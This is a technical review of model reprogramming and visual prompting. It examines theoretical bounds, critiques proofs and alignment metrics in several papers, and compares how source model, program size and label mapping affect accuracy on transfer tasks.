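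The loss can then fall further only if the weights grow, and the examples nearest to the boundary dominate the gradient. The researchers use earlier theorems about this late phase to show that every neuron with a positive output weight either becomes negligible or ends up pointing along v₊, the shortest vector for which v₊ · x is at least 1 for every class 1 training example. Neurons with negative output weights do the same with v₋, the corresponding vector for class −1.

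Neurons that point the same way add up to one big neuron, so the output has the same sign as

relu(v₊ · x) − relu(v₋ · x)

After this training, a network of any width behaves like two neurons, which is bad for reprogramming. In a random network, a program can silence the unhelpful neurons and keep the helpful ones. But in the trained network, all the neurons that raise the output respond to the same direction, so a program can't get a different direction by selecting among them.

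### The proof in three lines

Suppose that the target task is to put x in class 1 and −x in class −1, and let u = v₊ − v₋. A relu never reverses the order of two numbers, so with any program p:

1. A positive output for p + x requires v₊ · (p + x) > v₋ · (p + x), which means u · p + u · x > 0.
2. A negative output for p − x requires u · p − u · x < 0.
3. Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives 2u · x > 0.

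Therefore, if u · x is negative, every program gets at least one of the two inputs wrong. A larger program doesn't help, because u · x doesn't depend on p.

Englert and Lazić use the same target task as before, a pattern φ or its negative in which each of the d values flips with probability ½ − τ. The inputs x and −x are equally likely and belong to opposite classes, so the network can get at most half of the examples right among pairs where u · x has the wrong sign. If u · φ is negative, most pairs are like this, and only noise can give the others the right sign. Proposition 4 turns this into a bound:

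accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ exp(−2dτ² cos² θ)

where θ is the angle between u and φ. If that angle stays fixed while d grows, the best possible accuracy approaches 50%, which is no better than guessing. The noise can even increase with d, provided that 1/τ grows more slowly than √d.

The bound is much weaker for a pattern that has nothing to do with the source task. In d dimensions, the cosine of the angle between u and a random pattern is typically about 1/√d, so d cos² θ is about 1 however large d is. With a quarter of the values flipped, the bound is then about 94%, which hardly rules anything out. (It is loose in this range. Without noise, the three-line argument gives a limit of 50% for any pattern on the wrong side.)

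### Can the reprogrammer just swap the labels?

Englert and Lazić point out that choosing a different label mapping in advance doesn't prevent the failure. Two classes allow only two one-to-one mappings, and with either one, half of all patterns lie on the wrong side. But a reprogrammer who has seen the task can pick the mapping that suits it. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of u · x in the argument, so the theorem no longer applies.

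The network that learned to tell (1, 0) from (0, 1) has v₊ = (1, 0) and v₋ = (0, 1), so it computes relu(x₁) − relu(x₂), up to a positive factor. The target task is to put (−1, 1) in class 1 and (1, −1) in class −1. Adding the program (5, 5) turns these inputs into (4, 6) and (6, 4), and the network outputs −2 and 2. Both answers are wrong, so swapping the labels corrects both.

The same trick works in general. If v₊ and v₋ don't point in exactly opposite directions, there is a program p for which v₊ · p and v₋ · p are equal and large enough to keep both relus on. The output is then u · x. With the labels swapped, the network makes errors only when noise changes the sign of u · x, which happens with probability at most exp(−2dτ² cos² θ). (If the vectors are exactly opposite, the network needs no program.) The table gives both limits for d = 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST digit, with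 a quarter of the values flipped.

| cos θ before swapping | Original labels, any program | Swapped labels, best program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | at most 50.0% | over 99.9% |
| −0.2 | at most 51.0% | at least 98.0% |
| −0.1 | at most 68.8% | at least 62.5% |

The most decisive failures in the theorem are therefore the easiest to fix. Fixing them may require larger program values than real pixels allow, but the theorem doesn't limit the program either.

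Ye and colleagues split the expressivity limit exactly into two parts: the information about the correct answer that the source labels lose, and the extra error caused by restrictions on the label mapping. In the failure Englert and Lazić describe, the source labels can preserve nearly all the information, only reversed, and the fixed mapping causes the error.

The theorem probably doesn't explain why Zheng and colleagues couldn't reprogram Chinese-digit networks to classify MNIST. Before they trained the program, the digit networks gave almost all target images the same few labels. The researchers concluded that remapping labels according to these predictions could help with at most three of the ten classes. But their argument doesn't cover mappings that change as the program trains, or a readout that combines all ten scores.

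### Does longer training make real networks harder to reprogram?

Englert and Lazić left this question to future work. A fairly simple way to answer it would be to save copies of one network at several points in its training, then train a program for each copy. No one seems to have published such an experiment, and the related evidence is mixed.

The closest result suggests the opposite. *DAGPrompT* (2025) uses learned prompts to adapt graph networks, which process data made of linked items. On one dataset, the researchers pretrained the network for either 30 or 200 passes. After the longer pretraining, the loss on the new task fell faster and ended lower. But 200 passes may be far from the endless training in the theorem.

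*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that pretraining a language model for longer can make it worse after fine-tuning. The paper attributes this to the model becoming more sensitive to changes in its weights, and its theory predicts the most damage when the pretraining and fine-tuning tasks are badly matched. Reprogramming leaves the weights unchanged, so this explanation doesn't directly apply to it.

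Work on in-context learning, where a model works out a task from examples in its input, is more relevant to prompts. Some small transformers first use the examples, but lose this ability as training continues and they come to rely on answers stored in their weights. *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025) found that this order depends on the task. In-context learning faded when the model was learning to classify handwritten characters, but it appeared only late in training when the model was fitting sine waves.

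*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) explains the fading as a trade-off between loss and complexity. A solution that memorises the training tasks is more complex than one that generalises, but it can eventually reach a lower training loss. The study also found fading in a one-layer transformer that never develops induction heads, the attention mechanism that some earlier explanations relied on. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) argues that the generalising solution is approximately a simplified version of the memorising one. On this account, the model passes through the generalising solution on the way to memorising, and generalises only because it hasn't yet fully fitted its training data.

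A model that has stopped using examples in its input should be harder to reprogram with a prompt made of examples. It might still respond to a soft prompt, which can put the model into internal states that no real tokens would produce. These studies concern in-context examples, so they don't show whether a soft prompt would work.

### Which pretraining makes a model easier to reprogram?

The cleanest evidence comes from experiments with coin flips, where the best possible predictions are known exactly. Genewein and colleagues pretrained a one-layer transformer and an LSTM (a kind of recurrent network) to predict flips of coins with random biases. They then trained soft prompts of six vectors. For a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, a soft prompt made both networks predict as well as possible, which none of the 64 possible sequences of six real flips did.

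No prompt reached the best possible score on an equal mixture of 20% and 80% coins, as Bayesian theory predicts for an ideal predictor. Prompts of 25 vectors still fell short, but changing the weights solved the problem. So the pretraining data determined which target tasks a prompt could handle perfectly, even when the prompt could contain any numbers.

The researchers also tried soft prompts on untrained networks. The untrained transformer came close to the best score on the mixture, although its predictions quickly got worse beyond 50 flips, the length they had trained the prompt on. The untrained LSTM barely responded. The two architectures behaved very similarly once pretrained, so pretraining seems to have mattered more for the LSTM.

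For images, Li and colleagues applied the same methods to a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and a ResNeXt-101 trained on Instagram pictures. With the linear readout and no program training, average accuracy over 12 target tasks was 68.6% for the ImageNet network and 78.2% for the Instagram network. The Instagram network did better on every task except photographed house numbers, where it scored 56.5% and the ImageNet network scored 72.3%. The Instagram network is also much larger, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the pictures.

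Language models can also learn to forecast time series, which are very different from text. Studies of this usually train more than a program, so they are only indirect evidence about reprogramming. In *Context-Alignment* (2025), forecasts by the language model GPT-2 got worse as researchers replaced more of its pretrained weights with random ones. *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting* (2026) tested a method that converts the series into a form suited to the language model. Pretrained weights beat random ones on all 17 tests, though removing the language model worked best on five of them. Randomly initialised models collapsed when their weights were frozen, which is the finding closest to reprogramming.

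Pretraining's contribution is less clear when the weights can change. *Random Initialization Can't Catch Up* (2025) reports that models with random starting weights stopped improving while pretrained ones kept improving. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026), pretrained models were far ahead after 128 training steps, but both kinds had similar errors by step 4,096. The paper concludes that pretraining speeds up learning without changing the final solution. A random network can't catch up this way during reprogramming, because its weights stay fixed.

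There is also a theoretical argument that better source models are easier to reprogram. Chung, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Reprogramming Demystified*, analyse very wide networks, which behave like a simpler kind of model called a kernel method. They build a table with an entry for each pair of target examples. The entry measures how much adjusting the input and output maps for one example would also change the answer for the other. They prove that the average squared error on the N training examples is at most

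(‖Y‖²/N) · σ/(σ + λ)

where Y contains the correct answers, σ is the strength of a penalty against overfitting, and λ is the table's smallest eigenvalue. If λ is close to zero, there is some combination of answers that the adjustments can hardly change. Under further assumptions, Chung and colleagues link λ to the corresponding eigenvalue for the source model, and they use this to explain why more effective source models tend to reprogram better.

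But success on the source task isn't enough. The network in Englert and Lazić's theorem classifies all its training data correctly, yet it can still fail on the target task when the label mapping is fixed. The two theories are compatible because Chung and colleagues let the reprogrammer train a linear output map, which can reverse the sign of the network's answer.

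## Can success be predicted before a program is trained?

Nobody can yet reliably predict whether a program will work without training one. Researchers have proposed three theoretical predictors, based on how well the gradients of the target images agree, how close the target data come to the source data inside the network, and how easily adjustments can change the network's outputs. All three have serious gaps. Simpler tests, which run the target data through the frozen network once, have predicted success better, but they also miss some cases.

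### A linear estimate of the loss

Zheng and colleagues start from the loss averaged over all the target images. If the program p is small, it changes the loss on image i by about p · gᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixels of the frame. Averaging over the images gives

L(p) ≈ L(0) + p · g

where L(0) is the loss with a blank frame and g is the average of the gradients gᵢ. Every program value must lie between −1 and 1. To make p · g as negative as possible, the reprogrammer sets a value to −1 wherever g is positive and to 1 wherever it is negative. So the best program in this approximation is −sign(g), and the predicted loss falls by

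‖g‖₁ = |g₁| + |g₂| + …

The fall is larger when the individual gradients are large and when they point in similar directions, because opposing gradients cancel in the average. The sum also has one term per program value, so a bigger frame should make the fall larger as long as the typical gradient doesn't shrink.

Zheng and colleagues use the formula to work out which factors matter, not to predict how far the loss will actually fall. Suppose the loss starts at 5 and g has a magnitude of 0.0001 for each of the 148,176 values in a frame. The formula predicts a fall of about 14.8, but this loss can't go below zero. The formula is a linear approximation, which is reliable only for small changes or for nearly linear networks, but a program can use the full range of pixel values.

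### Do the gradients agree?

They measure agreement with a number they call gradient alignment:

r = ‖g‖₁ / (average of ‖gᵢ‖₁)

The ratio r runs from 0, when the gradients cancel completely, to 1. If two images have gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1), the average is (1, 0), so ‖g‖₁ = 1, while each gradient has ‖gᵢ‖₁ = 2. Here r = 1/2, because the gradients are equal on the first pixel and cancel on the second.

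These two gradients are orthogonal, since 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. Yet Zheng and colleagues write that orthogonal gradients are enough to make r equal 1. Their example, (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0), does give r = 1, but only because no pixel affects both images, so nothing cancels. In general, r is 1 exactly when no pixel has a positive gradient for one image and a negative gradient for another.

The mistake matters because they then suggest that high alignment is likely in high-dimensional spaces, where random vectors are nearly orthogonal. If the entries of n gradients are independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, r is about 1/√n, however many pixels there are. That is 14% for 50 images and 1.4% for 5,000, so values of r are comparable only when they come from the same number of images. The value of r also doesn't depend on the overall scale of the gradients. Dividing every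 gradient by 1,000 leaves r unchanged but makes the predicted fall in the loss 1,000 times smaller.

### Alignment before and after training

Zheng and colleagues measured r at the start and end of program training for each of their 14 combinations of network, source task and target task. The table gives the AlexNet values as percentages. "Worked" means an accuracy of at least 90%, "poor" means around 50%, and "failed" means below 30%.

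| What AlexNet trained on | Target task | r before | r after | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | Chinese digits | 19.3 | 19.4 | worked |
| ImageNet | MNIST | 29.0 | 18.8 | worked |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 13.6 | 11.3 | poor |
| MNIST | Chinese digits | 14.5 | 9.1 | poor |
| Chinese digits | MNIST | 92.1 | 5.3 | failed |
| Nothing | Chinese digits | 6.7 | 6.4 | failed |
| Nothing | MNIST | 5.0 | 6.0 | failed |

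Across all 14 cases, the correlation between accuracy and r was 0.98 after training. Before training, it wasn't statistically significant, mainly because the two cases that began with by far the highest alignment failed. These were AlexNet (92.1%) and the small network CWNet (92.8%), both trained on Chinese digits and then reprogrammed for MNIST.

Without those two cases, the correlation before training is above 0.8. So early alignment probably carries some information, but dropping inconvenient cases after seeing the results isn't a fair test. The untrained networks also account for part of the correlation, since they had both low alignment and low accuracy.

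Gradients can agree well even when reprogramming fails. Suppose a network labels every image A when the frame is blank, but half the images should get B and the other half C. One pixel controls the probability of A, and another controls the probability of B relative to C. The gradients might then be (10, 1) for the B images and (10, −1) for the C images, which gives r = 10/11, or 91%. Lowering the first pixel reduces the loss on every image but doesn't separate B from C. Once the probability of A is near zero, the gradients become (0, 1) and (0, −1), and r falls to 0.

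This fits the two failures, which both started at 9.9% accuracy, about what a network gets by giving every MNIST digit the same label. The same thing can happen with a linear classifier, which nobody can reprogram. If it has two labels and confidently gives every image the same one, the misclassified images all have gradients in the same direction and the correctly classified images have almost none, so r is close to 1.

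Englert and Lazić object that the correlation after training is unsurprising, and that it is unclear how anyone could use it to predict success. By then, the reprogrammer can just measure the accuracy. Part of the correlation may even be automatic, because an image has almost no gradient when the network confidently classifies it correctly. If only m images still have sizeable gradients, and these gradients are random, r is about 1/√m. Going from 4,000 errors to 500 would then raise r from 1.6% to 4.5%, although the gradients are no better aligned than before.

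The relationship is also weaker when the frame is small. With the smallest frame Zheng and colleagues tried, the ImageNet version of AlexNet classified 76.5% of MNIST digits correctly with an r of 7.2%, while the MNIST version classified only 49.1% of Chinese digits correctly with a higher r of 9.1%.

### A bound from speech recognition

A different idea is that reprogramming works when the program makes the target data look like source data to the network. *Voice2Series* (Yang, Tsai and Chen, 2021) turned this into a theorem. It also reprogrammed networks that recognise spoken commands to classify time series such as heart recordings and sensor readings. Its main model matched or beat the best published accuracy on 19 of 30 tasks.

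Let f(x) be the source model's probabilities for its K labels, and let z(x) be the raw scores from which it computes them. The error on an example is the Euclidean distance between f(x) and the correct answer, written as a list with 1 for the right label and 0 for the others. It can be anything from 0 to √2. The theorem states that

average target error ≤ average source error + 2√K · W₁

Here W₁ is the Wasserstein-1 distance between the raw scores for source examples and those for target examples with the trained program added. If you picture each set of scores as a cloud of points, W₁ is the smallest average distance the points of one cloud have to move to turn it into the other.

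The theorem makes these assumptions:

- Each target label has its own source label.
- The loss on the target task is the source model's loss after this relabelling.
- The program is the one with the lowest average loss over the whole target distribution.
- The source and target examples are independent random draws.

The theorem is false as stated. For example, a source model may tell cats from dogs almost perfectly, while the target task uses the same photographs but assigns each one's correct answer by coin flip. The average error is then √2/2, or about 0.71, with any program. With a blank program, the two clouds are identical and W₁ is 0, so the theorem would put the average error close to zero.

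The proof has two errors. One step bounds the average difference between the outputs for a random source example and a random target example by a multiple of W₁. This fails even when the clouds are identical, because W₁ is then zero but one example may be a cat and the other a dog, so their outputs can differ. Another step assumes that both examples have the same correct label, but they are drawn independently, so their labels may differ. A repaired version would compare the cloud of target examples in each class with the cloud of source examples in the matching class. This gives a valid bound without the factor 2√K.

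### Does the distance predict anything?

The distance can't be computed before training because it depends on the trained program. Yang and colleagues tracked an approximation of it during training and found that it fell along with the test loss. The bound's value is uninformative. For their best source model, which recognises 35 spoken words, the distance was 1.83, which puts the bound above 20, but the error can't exceed 1.41.

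The distance did rank their source models well. The table gives averages over the 30 target tasks.

| Source model | Source loss | Distance after training | Target accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention network | 0.171 | 1.83 | 89.4 |
| Attention network with U-Net | 0.173 | 1.87 | 87.4 |
| ResNet | 0.179 | 1.89 | 87.0 |
| Temporal convolution network | 0.176 | 1.90 | 86.2 |
| VGGish | 0.195 | 4.72 | 67.0 |
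| VGGish, first trained on AudioSet | 0.198 | 4.96 | 62.8 |
| OpenL3 | 0.215 | 5.31 | 60.3 |

The distance puts all seven models in the right order. But the source loss, which is available before training a program, orders 20 of the 21 possible pairs correctly, and source accuracy orders 17 correctly. So this experiment mostly supports choosing the model with the lowest source loss among those trained on the same source task. It doesn't test whether the distance or the loss can predict which target tasks a given model will be good at.

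The amount of source data predicted target accuracy poorly. Yang and colleagues trained three of these architectures on different source datasets. Average target accuracy was 80 to 82% with two million AudioSet clips, 83 to 85% with about 2,000 clips of environmental sounds, and 86 to 89% with 105,000 spoken commands. They suggest that the spoken commands worked best because they are short, like the target series.

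### The kernel account

Chung and colleagues calculate each entry in their table of example pairs with the neural tangent kernel. If θ contains all the adjustable numbers in the input and output maps, the kernel for examples x and x′ is

k(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

where ∇f is the gradient of the reprogrammed model's output with respect to θ. In very wide networks, the kernel hardly changes during training, so a formula can replace the optimiser. For a task with one output and N training examples, the average squared error on those examples is

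(1/N) Σ (σ/(σ + λᵢ))² (uᵢ · Y)²

Y is again the list of correct answers, σ is the overfitting penalty, and λᵢ and uᵢ are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the table. Each eigenvector is a pattern of answers across the training examples, and its eigenvalue measures how easily the adjustments can produce that pattern.

Chung and colleagues get their upper bound by using the smallest eigenvalue for every pattern, which ignores which patterns matter for the task. If the eigenvalues are 99 and 0 and σ = 1, the error is 0.01% of the error of a model that always outputs zero when the correct answers match the first pattern, and 100% when they match the second. The bound is 100% in both cases.

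A smallest eigenvalue of zero is normal for a program. In these experiments, the frame had 1,344 adjustable values and the output map had at most 100. Each image has ten outputs, so with more than 144 images, the outputs outnumber the adjustable values and the smallest eigenvalue must be zero. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. When the smallest eigenvalue is zero, the bound guarantees only that the reprogrammed model does no worse on its training data than a model that always outputs zero.

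To connect the source and target tasks, Chung and colleagues assume that the source model is itself a kernel method and that the output map is a matrix. They also need at least one of two further conditions:

- Changes to the input must have a rich enough effect on the source model's internal features. The researchers describe this condition as "not practically identifiable", because those features aren't uniquely defined.
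- The target data must be similar enough to the source data, as measured by the source model's kernel. They could test this one, and they found that it held for their VGG and ResNet models but not for some of their plain convolutional networks.

Under these conditions, the theory gives a lower bound on the target task's smallest eigenvalue, which rises with the source model's smallest eigenvalue. But this bound is a product, and one of its factors is normally zero. For a frame, the factor is zero because the program can't change the pixels in the middle. For the output map, the zero comes from a table with one row per source example, whose rank can't exceed the number of source labels. Good source models may well be easier to reprogram, but the theory doesn't establish this for programs.

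### Lower loss, but still guessing

The experiments don't establish it either. Chung and colleagues trained small networks of various depths on ten ImageNet classes, then reprogrammed them for CIFAR-10 with a frame four pixels wide. Accuracy was between 7% and 16%, while guessing would give 10%.

The researchers nevertheless count the VGG and ResNet results as support, because loss tended to fall as the source model got deeper. For the VGG models, loss fell from 18.4 to 5.9, but accuracy also fell, from 14.0% to 10.1%. The loss figures look like cross-entropy, which is very high when a network is confidently wrong. A model that gives each of the ten labels a probability of 10% has a cross-entropy loss of 2.3. All the framed models had higher losses than that, so the deeper networks were mostly just less confident in their wrong answers.

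Accuracy was much higher, at 38 to 48%, when a fully connected layer replaced the frame. That layer has about 5.3 million weights and recomputes every input pixel from the image, so it is far more flexible than a program. Frames also worked when the researchers put CLIP, the pretrained image-and-text model, in front of a small trained network. As that network grew from one layer to four, source accuracy rose steadily from 52.4% to 65.4%, but accuracy with a frame rose from 46.6% to 50.1% at two layers, then fell to 49.5% and 48.0%.

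### A theory that starts from the maps

Ye and colleagues point out that earlier theories all rely on assumptions about the source model. Theirs counts what the input and output maps can do instead. Let A be the largest number of different ways the input map can make the source model label 2n target examples, and let B be the largest number of ways the output map can relabel any one of those results. With probability at least 1 − δ, the trained model's error rate exceeds that of the best permitted pair of maps by at most

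η + 4√6 · √((log A + log B + log(1/δ))/n)

where n is the number of training examples and η is the optimiser's shortfall on them.

This bound is very conservative. In their experiment with rotated digits, A is at most 4 and B at most 1,024. With η = 0, the bound requires about 109,000 examples to guarantee, with 95% probability, an error rate within ten percentage points of the best, but 50 were enough in practice. The bound also doesn't measure how good the best pair of maps is. For source models that output scores, Ye and colleagues derive a separate limit on the gap between that pair and the best possible classifier. A reprogrammer can estimate this limit from data, but nobody seems to have used it to choose between source models yet.

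### Scores for choosing a source model

Choosing an existing network to fine-tune is a similar problem, and there are many scores for doing it. According to *ModelLens* (2026), the training-free scores are typically computed by running the target data through each candidate once and comparing its features or outputs with the correct labels. LogME, one of the best known, measures how probable the correct labels are under a linear layer added on top of the network's features, averaged over all the weights that layer might have. With tens of thousands of candidates, even one pass through each takes too much computation.

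These scores are only moderately accurate. *Occam's model* (2025) tested three of them on 24 image models and three target datasets. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, LogME averaged 0.395, while TransRate and the paper's own score both averaged 0.464. TransRate got 0.80 for cars but only 0.16 for textures.

*BeST* (2025) is closer to reprogramming because it keeps the source model frozen. It rounds the model's outputs to a limited number of levels, calculates the best mapping from these to the target labels, and ranks models by how well their mappings perform. In effect, this tests the label mapping without a program. No published score seems to be designed to rank source models by how well a trained program would work on them.

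The closest thing to a prediction of success before training is a score that compares methods for a single model. In *When Does Visual Prompting Outperform Linear Probing for Vision-Language Models?*, Tsao, Hsiung and colleagues (2024) use it to predict when a program will beat a linear probe, which is a trained linear layer on the network's internal features. They calculate LogME with and without a program, then subtract the second value from the first. A positive difference predicts that the program will do better.

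Predicting success before training requires a substitute for the trained program. One substitute is the program from the linear estimate, which sets each pixel to its highest or lowest value according to the sign of the average gradient over about 1,000 images. For CLIP on a set of satellite images, the score based on this substitute took 27 seconds to compute, compared with 2,370 seconds to train a linear probe.

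They tested the score on 12 datasets with each of five models. The score picked the right method in 46 of the 60 cases with the substitute program, 48 with fully trained programs, and 32 with no program. So the linear estimate can produce a useful substitute for a trained program, even though it is a poor explanation of why reprogramming works. The score was less consistent at ranking datasets by how much a program would help. Its rank correlation with the actual gains ranged from 0.42 to 0.64, and for ResNet-18 the ranking was better without any program.

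### One pass through the data

The most direct test is to measure how accurate the frozen network already is with a good readout. The linear readout of Li and colleagues does this in a single pass, without computing gradients. It averages each of the source model's 1,000 output scores within each target class and measures how the scores vary together within classes. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard formula, then turns these statistics into a linear output map. The reprogrammer can achieve the resulting accuracy by using this map.

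Li and colleagues compare this one-pass readout with training a program and a linear output map together for 200 passes. With a frame, the readout's average accuracy over 12 tasks is higher by 12.3 percentage points for ResNet-18 and by 6.3 for the larger Instagram network.

In their results for ResNet-18, the rank correlation between accuracy with the quick one-pass readout and accuracy with a trained program is 0.91 across the 12 tasks. Much of this probably reflects how hard the tasks are, since telling car models apart is difficult with any method. The readout also does well at choosing between the two networks. The Instagram network was better with a trained program on all 12 tasks, and the readout favoured it on 11. With only two networks, though, always picking the larger one would have been right every time.

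Photographed house numbers were the exception. Trained programs were more accurate than the one-pass readout by 29.2 points with the Instagram network and 9.8 points with ResNet-18. The programs brought out differences between the digits that the readout couldn't detect in the original outputs, so a low one-pass score doesn't prove that reprogramming will fail. To address this, Li and colleagues offer 20 optional passes of program training and use validation data to decide whether to keep the result. With a frame on ResNet-18, this training raised accuracy by 4.7 points on house numbers but by only 0.7 on average over all 12 tasks.

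## How much do model size, program size and label choice matter?

Label choice has made the biggest difference in experiments with image classifiers. With a frame on ResNet-18, replacing randomly chosen labels with a well-chosen mapping raised average accuracy over 12 target tasks from 27.2% to 46.7%. Switching to a network with more than twice as many weights added only about five percentage points. Program size matters too, but a program with about 3,000 adjustable values has beaten one with 150,000. Researchers often change two or three of these at once, which makes their headline scores hard to compare.

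### Did CWNet fail because it is small?

Zheng and colleagues list small source models among the cases where reprogramming works badly. Their only evidence was CWNet, a small model trained on handwritten digits alone, and AlexNet did almost as badly after the same training. CWNet reached 45.3% accuracy on Chinese digits and AlexNet reached 49.1%, while on MNIST they reached 19.1% and 21.8%. With 1,000 test images, chance could explain both gaps. Training on ImageNet instead of digits made a far bigger difference.

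CWNet isn't very small. It has four convolutional layers, two fully connected layers of 200 neurons and an output layer, only one layer fewer than AlexNet. If its layers are connected in the usual way, the first fully connected layer alone needs at least 36 million weights for images of 224 by 224 pixels, more than the 25.6 million in all of ResNet-50. EfficientNet is probably the smallest network in the study, because the version designed for images of this size has only about 5 million weights. Yet with ImageNet weights it did slightly better on both kinds of digits than AlexNet, which has about 60 million.

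Larger networks weren't consistently easier to reprogram among the untrained ones that Englert and Lazić tested, either. The 152-layer ResNet was among the hardest to reprogram, and EfficientNet-B0, the smallest of the six, was the easiest. But once trained, the 152-layer ResNet did about as well on digits as smaller trained ResNets, so its size isn't an obstacle in itself.

### Larger networks with the same training data

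Chen, Yao and colleagues (2022) ran a cleaner test of size in *Understanding and Improving Visual Prompting*. They reprogrammed ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet, with the same kind of frame and the same method of matching labels. ResNet-50 did better on 10 of the 13 target tasks. Its largest gain was on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, where accuracy rose from 24.8% to 38.9%. (The paper's text lists CIFAR-100 among the tasks where accuracy fell, but its results show the opposite.) ResNet-50 did worse on flowers, satellite images and ABIDE, a very small set of brain-scan data.

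Without ABIDE, reprogramming averaged 40.6% accuracy on ResNet-18 and 45.4% on ResNet-50. A linear layer trained on their internal features improved by about the same amount, from 67.9% to 72.4%. So the larger network seems to have better features for these tasks, and there is no sign that programs benefit more from it than other methods do.

More recently, *ES-VP* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same trend when it tested five methods on texture recognition with the same two ResNets. All five did better with ResNet-50, by 4.5 to 10.8 points. A frame with a label mapping improved from 35.2% to 40.5%. The other four methods train an output layer, vary the program from image to image, or do both, so they don't test a single program on its own.

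### Soft prompts in larger language models

ResNet-50 is only about twice the size of ResNet-18. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) covered a much wider range. It tested soft prompts on versions of T5, a Google language model, that ranged from fewer than 100 million to 11 billion parameters. On a set of language-understanding tasks, soft prompts performed far worse than full fine-tuning for the small models. The gap narrowed as the models grew and had almost disappeared at 11 billion parameters.

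T5 writes its answers as text, so the researchers didn't need to add an output layer, and the improvement came from changing the input alone. Larger models also had larger programs, because each prompt vector has 512 values in the smallest T5 and 4,096 in the largest. But this probably doesn't explain the trend, since a prompt of one vector already worked well with the largest model.

Today's leading language models probably have far more than 11 billion parameters. The gap can't narrow much further on the tasks from 2021, so researchers would need harder tasks to show that prompts keep getting more powerful.

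### Wider and narrower frames

Zheng and colleagues varied the program's size while keeping the source model and labels fixed. They trained frames with outer widths of 224, 128 and 64 pixels. The table gives reprogramming accuracy on MNIST, along with the number of colour values in each frame around a 28 by 28 digit.

| Outer width | Adjustable values | EfficientNet | AlexNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
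| 224 | 148,176 | 90.6 | 90.1 |
| 128 | 46,800 | 84.0 | 84.6 |
| 64 | 9,936 | 70.6 | 76.5 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that program size has a much more marginal effect than gradient alignment, and that small frames are usually enough. That is a generous description of EfficientNet's results, because its error rate more than tripled, from 9.4% to 29.4%. Still, the smallest frame has only a fifteenth of the values and gets most of the digits right. On Chinese digits, EfficientNet's accuracy fell less, from 98.1% to 89.9%. (Those images are originally 64 pixels wide, which would leave no room for the smallest frame, so the researchers presumably shrank them.)

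A larger image also leaves less room for the frame. Chen and colleagues found that enlarging small images to 128 by 128 pixels improved accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, traffic signs and house numbers, even though it cuts the frame around a CIFAR image from 147,456 values to 101,376. The benefit of making the image easier for the network to process evidently outweighed the loss of program values.

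The small and faint programs of 2018 also worked on MNIST, at lower accuracy. In the most extreme version, Elsayed and colleagues hid both the digit and the program in an ordinary photograph. They scrambled the digit's pixels, scaled the digit and program down to a small fraction of the normal range, and added them to the photograph. The result looked very similar to the original, but Inception V3 could still classify the digits. The program in this case was faint but covered most of the image.

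### Programs with a few thousand values

More adjustable values can even make a program worse. *LoR-VP* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested several designs on vision transformers, with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as the target tasks. One design gives every patch of the enlarged image its own pattern, which takes 150,528 values. Another repeats a single pattern on every patch. For the transformer with patches of 32 by 32 pixels, the repeated pattern has only 3,072 values, yet it was more accurate.

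The larger program could have reproduced the smaller one by using the same pattern everywhere, so it can't be less expressive. Either the optimiser failed to find a good program or the extra freedom led to overfitting. Jin and colleagues explain the result by arguing that sharing information between patches helps.

Their final design is a compromise in which the program for each colour is the product of a 224 by 4 matrix and a 4 by 224 matrix. Every row of the pattern is a mixture of the same four rows, so the program needs only 5,376 values. With ResNet-18 and iterative label mapping, this design reached 62.2% accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, while a frame with about 147,000 values reached 14.1%.

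The size of the program explains little of this gap. The new method, which enlarges each photograph to fill the input, scored 40.8% with a fixed label mapping and no program. This works because the classes in Tiny-ImageNet come from ImageNet, so the source model already recognises them if the pictures are large enough.

The best program size also depends on the output map. With a trained output layer, using more than four rows did not help. With iterative label mapping, which has no trained parameters, about 16 rows worked best, apparently because the program had to do more of the adaptation to the new task.

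Soft prompts may also need far fewer values for ordinary tasks than they usually have, although a prompt's length limits how many arbitrary answers it can store. *Low-Rank Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models with Fixed-Token Bases* (2026) applies the same matrix trick to text prompts for CLIP. On seven benchmarks with few training examples, the smaller prompts matched or beat ordinary ones. The gains were clearest on classes that weren't in the training data, which suggests that the restriction reduces overfitting.

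### Matching the labels

The label mapping can change while the program and the source model stay the same. *Bayesian-guided Label Mapping for Visual Reprogramming* compares several ways to choose the mapping on 12 target tasks, with frames as the programs and ResNet-18 as the source model.

| Label mapping | How it works | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | pairs labels arbitrarily and never changes them | 27.2 |
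| Frequency-based | pairs labels using predictions made before the program is trained | 37.2 |
| Iterative | repeats the frequency-based pairing after each pass | 40.6 |
| Bayesian | gives each target label a weighted mixture of source labels | 45.3 |
| Bayesian, using several predictions per image | also counts the model's less likely answers | 46.7 |
| Trained layer | learns all the weights by gradient descent | 56.3 |

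One-to-one mappings waste information. In CIFAR-10, the best source label for automobiles is "moving van", but the frequency-based method has already given that label to trucks. A many-to-one mapping avoids this kind of loss by letting several source labels count towards one target label. The Bayesian method goes further, because a source label can also count towards several target labels. Its weights start from

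N(s, t) / (N(s) + 1)

where N(s) is the number of training images that the source model gives label s, and N(s, t) is how many of those belong to target class t. Suppose the model labels 99 images "moving van", and 60 of them are trucks and 39 are automobiles. The label then gets a weight of 0.60 for trucks and 0.39 for automobiles. After rescaling the weights so that they add up to 1 for each target class, the method uses them to combine all 1,000 output scores. This takes counting but no gradient descent.

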